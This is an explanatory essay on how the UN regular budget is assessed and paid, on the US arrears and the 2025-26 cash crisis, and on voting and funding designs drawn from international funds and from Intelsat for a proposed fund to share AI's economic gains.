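The regular budget pays for the UN's headquarters, meetings and political work. Every member must contribute, and the General Assembly resets each member's share every three years. The formula takes account of national income, debt and income per head, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* explains.

The calculation starts with a country's share of world income, averaged over several years. Poorer countries can subtract an eighth of their foreign debt from their income, as if they were repaying it over eight years. A country whose income per head is below the world average also gets a discount equal to 80% of the gap. If its people earn half the average, the gap is 50% and the discount is 40%. Richer members make up the difference. Finally, every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, no member pays more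 than 22%, and the least developed countries pay no more than 0.01%.

The United Nations budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion. The United States owed $759 million and China owed $690 million, or 20%, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*. Twenty-eight countries owed the minimum of $34,504 each.

Under the formula, China's share has risen from about 1% in 2000 as its economy has grown. The United States' share cannot rise in the same way because it is already at the maximum. If AI doubled American incomes and nobody else's, the United States would still pay 22%. An AI fund with the same ceiling could fail to collect much of the windfall it was meant to share.

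### One vote each

Each UN member has one vote, and the regular budget needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, or 129 countries if all 193 take part. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, includes 132 UN members, not counting China. They could adopt the budget without the support of any large contributor, though by Schaefer's figures they together pay about 11% of it.

Schaefer, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who wants Washington to use its money as leverage, points out that the United States pays more towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other countries combined. An American taxpayer might understandably want more than one vote in return, but the dues roughly follow ability to pay, and a rich citizen doesn't get extra votes at home for paying more tax.

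The case for giving payers more votes also depends on whose money it is. A donor can reasonably ask for a say in how a charity spends a gift. But if everyone is owed a share of AI's gains, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, the payers are closer to debtors, and debtors don't normally decide how the money they repay is spent.

A country that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, a penalty that is much harder on small countries. At 2026 rates, two years of regular and peacekeeping dues come to about $80,000 for Liberia and $4.3 billion for the United States. In 2025, Afghanistan, Ecuador and Venezuela got no exemption from the penalty. The United States would keep its most important power, its Security Council veto, even if it lost its Assembly vote.

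### How the United States got an informal veto

In the early 1980s the United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget and often lost votes on how to spend it. In 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, which would cut the American share to 20% unless the UN weighted votes on budgetary matters by what each member paid.

The UN didn't do that, and most of its members didn't want to. But in December 1986 the Assembly agreed that a smaller committee of member states would try to settle the outline of each budget by consensus, and that its main budget committee would look for the broadest possible agreement. Every country kept its one vote and the Charter stayed the same, but the United States had gained an informal veto over the size of the budget by withholding money.

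That veto had limits. In December 2007 the Assembly adopted a budget by 142 votes to one, with the United States opposed. The withholding has had a longer-lasting effect, as the United States still pays some of its dues about a year late, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* traces to President Reagan's withholdings.

By the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it again risked losing its Assembly vote. Congress then passed the Helms-Biden agreement, offering to pay the arrears in return for reforms. The UN lowered its ceiling on any one member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) presents the agreement as a possible model for Congress today. Other governments could conclude from it that a member can get its dues reduced by not paying them.

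### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

Late payment is common. With less than five weeks of 2025 left, only 145 of the 193 UN members had paid that year's dues in full, and Russia was among those that hadn't (UN News, 2025). The United States owed the most. At the end of April 2026 it owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget, 73% of all unpaid dues. China owed $429 million then, but by September it had paid its 2026 dues in full.

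In October 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a "race to bankruptcy" and proposed a budget 15.1% below that year's, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*. The Assembly cut the budget by $270 million, about half as much as he had proposed but still the largest reduction in the UN's history. In January, Guterres sent ambassadors a letter warning of "imminent financial collapse", according to CTV News' *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*.

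A UN rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if they had never paid it. Suppose the UN had a budget of $100 million, received $80 million and spent $78 million. It had $2 million left, but under the rule $22 million counted as unspent, and the UN had to take that amount off the next year's bills. Members who had paid nothing received credits too. The UN therefore collected less the following year, spent less, and owed its members another large credit at the end.

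UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. In the example, it would return $2 million instead of $22 million. Without the change, the UN would have had to credit members with $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its annual regular budget. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the reform to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair. He expected the regular budget to run out of cash by the end of August unless more money came in.

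On 15 September, a week before the Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders, the United States paid the UN $725 million. The payment secured the country's vote, but the United States still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) reports that it owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping at the end of that month. Part of the peacekeeping debt grows automatically because the UN charges the United States about 26% of the peacekeeping budget, while American law has capped the payment at 25% since 1994. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the difference adds roughly $60 million a year.

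In October Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027 and said the UN had already lost 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He also warned that efficiency could not make up for unstable funding.

Schaefer credits American pressure for the cuts, and the Assembly probably would not have made them in a year when everyone paid. But even he complains that Washington has not told many organisations what they must do to be paid, and that paying nothing is very disruptive. Congress wanted every international organisation that receives American money to sign an agreement giving US auditors access to its records, but no UN body had signed one by June 2026. A cash shortage can force an organisation to shrink, but it is less effective at producing specific changes.

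When a member withholds money, most of the harm falls on others. In December 2025, more than 40 countries complained that the cuts had fallen disproportionately on human rights work. Similarly, a mother might lose her payment from an AI fund because a distant government wants fewer officials at the fund's headquarters.

### Four funds with safeguards for both sides

Donors usually prefer votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the World Bank, while recipients prefer one vote per country, as in the UN General Assembly. Several international funds have sought a compromise, often a double majority, which requires separate majorities in two groups of members.

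The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, gave developing countries unusual bargaining power because China and India were going to need many refrigerators and wouldn't join until richer countries agreed to help pay for safer chemicals. The resulting Multilateral Fund has a 14-member committee, with seven seats each for developing and developed countries. The committee works by consensus, but if that failed, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. Four members of either group could therefore block a plan, so donors couldn't impose one or be forced to finance one.

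The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, measures the two majorities differently. If its 32-member council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors that have together provided 60% of the money. Only money that donors have paid counts, so a government can't gain votes just by pledging money. But the count is cumulative, so a large donor that stops paying keeps much of its influence.

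Requiring every member to agree protects each one from being outvoted, but it can leave a fund's intended recipients with nothing. The Green Climate Fund began with 12 board seats for developed countries, 12 for developing countries and no procedure for voting, so everyone had to agree. In July 2018 a board meeting in South Korea ended without approving any projects, and the fund's director resigned. The board adopted a voting procedure the next year, but a decision still needs at least four-fifths of the votes, or 20 out of 24 if everyone votes.

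The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria divides its 20 votes equally between donors and the side that uses the money. The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for business. The other group has seven seats for governments, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people affected by the diseases. If consensus fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of each group.

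| Body | Members with a vote | Majority needed if there is no consensus |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, on the budget | 193 countries | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Multilateral Fund | 7 developed and 7 developing countries | Two-thirds overall, with a majority in each group |
| Global Environment Facility | 32 council members | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 developed and 12 developing countries | At least four-fifths |
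| Global Fund | 10 on the donor side and 10 on the recipient side | Two-thirds of each group |

### Twenty seats, counted two ways

An AI fund might have ten payers and ten recipients on its board. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the whole board, 14 members can pass it and seven can block it. If it needs two-thirds of each group, seven payers and seven recipients have to agree. That is still 14 votes, but four members of either group can now block the proposal.

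| Votes in favour | Single two-thirds majority | Two-thirds of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 payers and 4 recipients | Passes | Fails |
| 4 payers and 10 recipients | Passes | Fails |
| 7 payers and 7 recipients | Passes | Passes |
| 10 payers and 6 recipients | Passes | Fails |

Suppose the payers want to give money only to countries that buy their AI services. If all members voted together, the ten payers could win by persuading four recipients, perhaps with promises of extra aid. If payers and recipients voted separately and both groups had to approve, the payers would need seven recipients. Separate votes would also stop ten recipients and four small payers from imposing a large bill on the other six payers.

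The last row shows the drawback of letting recipients block proposals. Sixteen of the 20 members support the proposal, and it still fails because four recipients object. They might be protecting their people from a bad deal, or one of them might be protecting a minister who has been stealing the money.

What happens after a failed vote matters as much as the number of votes needed. If every annual payment requires a new majority, four members can cut everyone off, but if last year's payments continue until the board changes them, those four can only block changes. Continuing payments by default suits a fund that pays for medicine or a regular income, but it makes a bad payee harder to remove. The Global Fund partly avoids this problem by letting its executive director change the payee while the country keeps its allocation.

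Separating payers from recipients also does little to reduce distrust between the payers. The United States and China would probably sit in the same group of an AI fund, and neither could block a decision without three allies. The United States could find them fairly easily, but China might not. China could ask to sit with the developing countries, as it often does in climate talks, but then it would be voting with the recipients while hosting some of the companies whose profits the fund is meant to share.

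### Votes that follow use

Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, based each member's votes on its investment, and its investment on how much it used the system. Its permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), set the investment share of each member's telephone company or ministry to match its share of the traffic. A country that made a tenth of the calls put up about a tenth of the capital and received about a tenth of the returns. A country that made no calls still had to hold a small minimum share.

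The treaty divided power between several bodies. In the Assembly of Parties, each government had one vote, and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The Assembly mostly dealt with general policy and long-term aims. The Board of Governors ran the business, and its votes were weighted by investment, though no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. Passing a proposal normally took two-thirds of the weighted votes and the support of at least four governors, so the largest investor could not act alone. Nearly all the governors together could also outvote the largest investors.

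These rules let power shift between countries without a new treaty each time. The American share fell from about 61% at the start to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s because other countries were making more calls. The United States accepted this partly because the system was making money and American companies built most of the satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out for decades and set up a rival network.

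Some researchers want to use Intelsat as the model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others have usually suggested the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Supporters of the Intelsat model think it is a valuable addition to these because countries would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. They also think Intelsat proves that governments can jointly build something valuable to both business and security, and that the United States and its allies can gain more this way than if the United States acts alone.

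Intelsat is a more convincing model for owning AI than for sharing its gains with the poor. If two countries each have 100 million working-age people, but 30% use AI in one and 3% in the other, votes based on use would give the first country ten times as many, assuming equal use per person. The second country probably needs the money more. A project could base votes on use and still put part of its profits in a separate fund with different rules, but members would have to agree to this before they knew how large the profits were.

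An AI project would also differ from Intelsat in where its assets were located. Intelsat owned its satellites, and they were in orbit, so a country that left could not seize them. An AI project would need data centres, each in some country's territory. The host government could cut off the power or seize the chips, whatever the board decided. Putting centres in several countries would reduce that danger but give more governments a chance to steal the models.

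### Who would be left without a vote

Even a fund that includes every state has to keep its board small enough to work. The Global Environment Facility has more than 180 participating countries but only 32 council seats, so most countries share a seat. A minister from Malawi may have to persuade several neighbours before anyone raises Malawi's problem at a council meeting. Taiwan would probably have no seat, and a dispute over who governs a country could leave its seat empty or held by someone who doesn't control the country.

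Middle-income countries could also belong to neither group. Malaysia, for example, might be too rich to receive money from an AI fund but have no AI companies large enough to pay into one. If AI took work from its factories and call centres, it would have a strong interest in the rules but no obvious seat from which to influence them.

Allocating votes by population would help large poor countries but make Tuvalu's vote too small to matter. India and China have about 35% of the world's people between them, so if they voted together, they could block anything that needed a two-thirds majority.

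A person who lives under an unelected government gets little from any of these formulas, because the government casts the vote. The Global Fund partly addresses this by giving patients and charities three of the ten votes in its recipient group. But the group needs only seven votes to approve a decision, so its seven governments can do so without the other three members. Those three can block a decision only if a government joins them. They still have a voice and some bargaining power, which is more than most proposals for sharing AI's gains offer. It is also more than people would get from a council appointed by governments, an option that only 11% chose in the Windfall Trust's survey.

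### What protects a fund when a member leaves?

Pledges are the easiest to get because a government can promise money without signing a treaty or paying anything at the start, but it can stop almost as easily. In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund. It had paid $1 billion when President Trump took office in 2017 and stopped the rest. Parts of the UN take the same risk on a larger scale. According to Schaefer, the United States provided more than half of all government contributions to the World Food Programme, the UN refugee agency and the UN migration agency in 2024. Almost all of that money was voluntary.

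Compulsory dues need much more agreement in advance than voluntary pledges do. Members have to accept a formula and a duty to pay. If they do this by treaty, the United States would need the support of two-thirds of its senators. The UN's experience shows that a legal duty can't force a powerful country to pay on time, but unpaid dues remain a debt, whereas a broken pledge to the Green Climate Fund left nothing to collect. The United States paid the UN $725 million in 2026 because it still owed the money and wanted to keep its vote.

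A fund can also limit how much it depends on one member by capping each member's share of contributions. The UN did this when it lowered its cap, although the United States wanted the change mainly to save money. With a 10% cap, no single exit could remove more than a tenth of the fund's income. But the cap would work badly if two countries had most of the gains from AI, because together they would pay only 20% of the bill and everyone else would have to pay the other 80%.

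With an endowment, members hand over the money at the beginning, and the fund invests it and spends the returns. The amount needed is:

endowment = annual payments ÷ annual return after inflation

At a return of 4%, an endowment has to be 25 times the annual payments it supports. Giving everyone in the world $10 a year would cost $83 billion a year and need an endowment of about $2.1 trillion, roughly the size of Norway's oil fund. Giving $10 a year to only the poorest tenth would need a little over $200 billion. A fund that spent all its money over ten years could give everyone $10 a year with about $670 billion, but it would then need new contributions.

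A payer that leaves cannot take back the money it has put into the endowment. The fund keeps some power over recipients because it can withhold a payment from a government that steals, but it no longer faces pressure from its payers. Managers who never have to ask for money again can become careless, and a board that needs large majorities may find them hard to remove. Few governments would hand over hundreds of billions of dollars on those terms, and those that feared a future rival would have even less reason to.

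The fund would need less cash at the start if AI companies or their owners transferred a small part of their stock to trustees to hold for it. The estimate for Sanders's bill assumes that half of the largest American AI companies is worth $7 trillion. On that assumption, a 1.5% stake in the companies would be worth $210 billion, enough to support that $10 a year for the poorest tenth. If AI profits grew, the trust would grow too, without anyone having to negotiate a larger payment.

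The trust's stake would lose value if the companies did badly, and it would produce no income until a company paid dividends or the trustees sold some shares. A later law could also reduce the stake without changing the trust itself. Altman has suggested that companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares each year, which they could do by issuing new shares to a national fund. Over ten years, this would dilute a 1.5% stake to about 1.2%, unless the original agreement protected it.

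| Protection | What it needs at the start | What happens when a member stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pledges | A promise | The money stops, usually with no debt left behind |
| Compulsory dues | A treaty and an agreed formula | The money stops, but the debt remains |
| Endowment | Very large payments from members | Payments continue from the money already collected |
| Shares held in trust | A transfer of stock and agreement on who votes with it | The trust keeps its shares, but future laws may reduce their value |

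Even an endowment or a trust has to keep its property somewhere. A government that can't vote on a fund's spending may still be able to freeze its bank account, as the United States froze Afghanistan's reserves, or stop a company from paying dividends to foreign trustees. Holding assets in several countries limits what any one of them can block. This is easy with bonds and gold but much harder with shares in a handful of mostly American AI companies, because American law applies to those shares even if the trustees keep the paperwork in Geneva.
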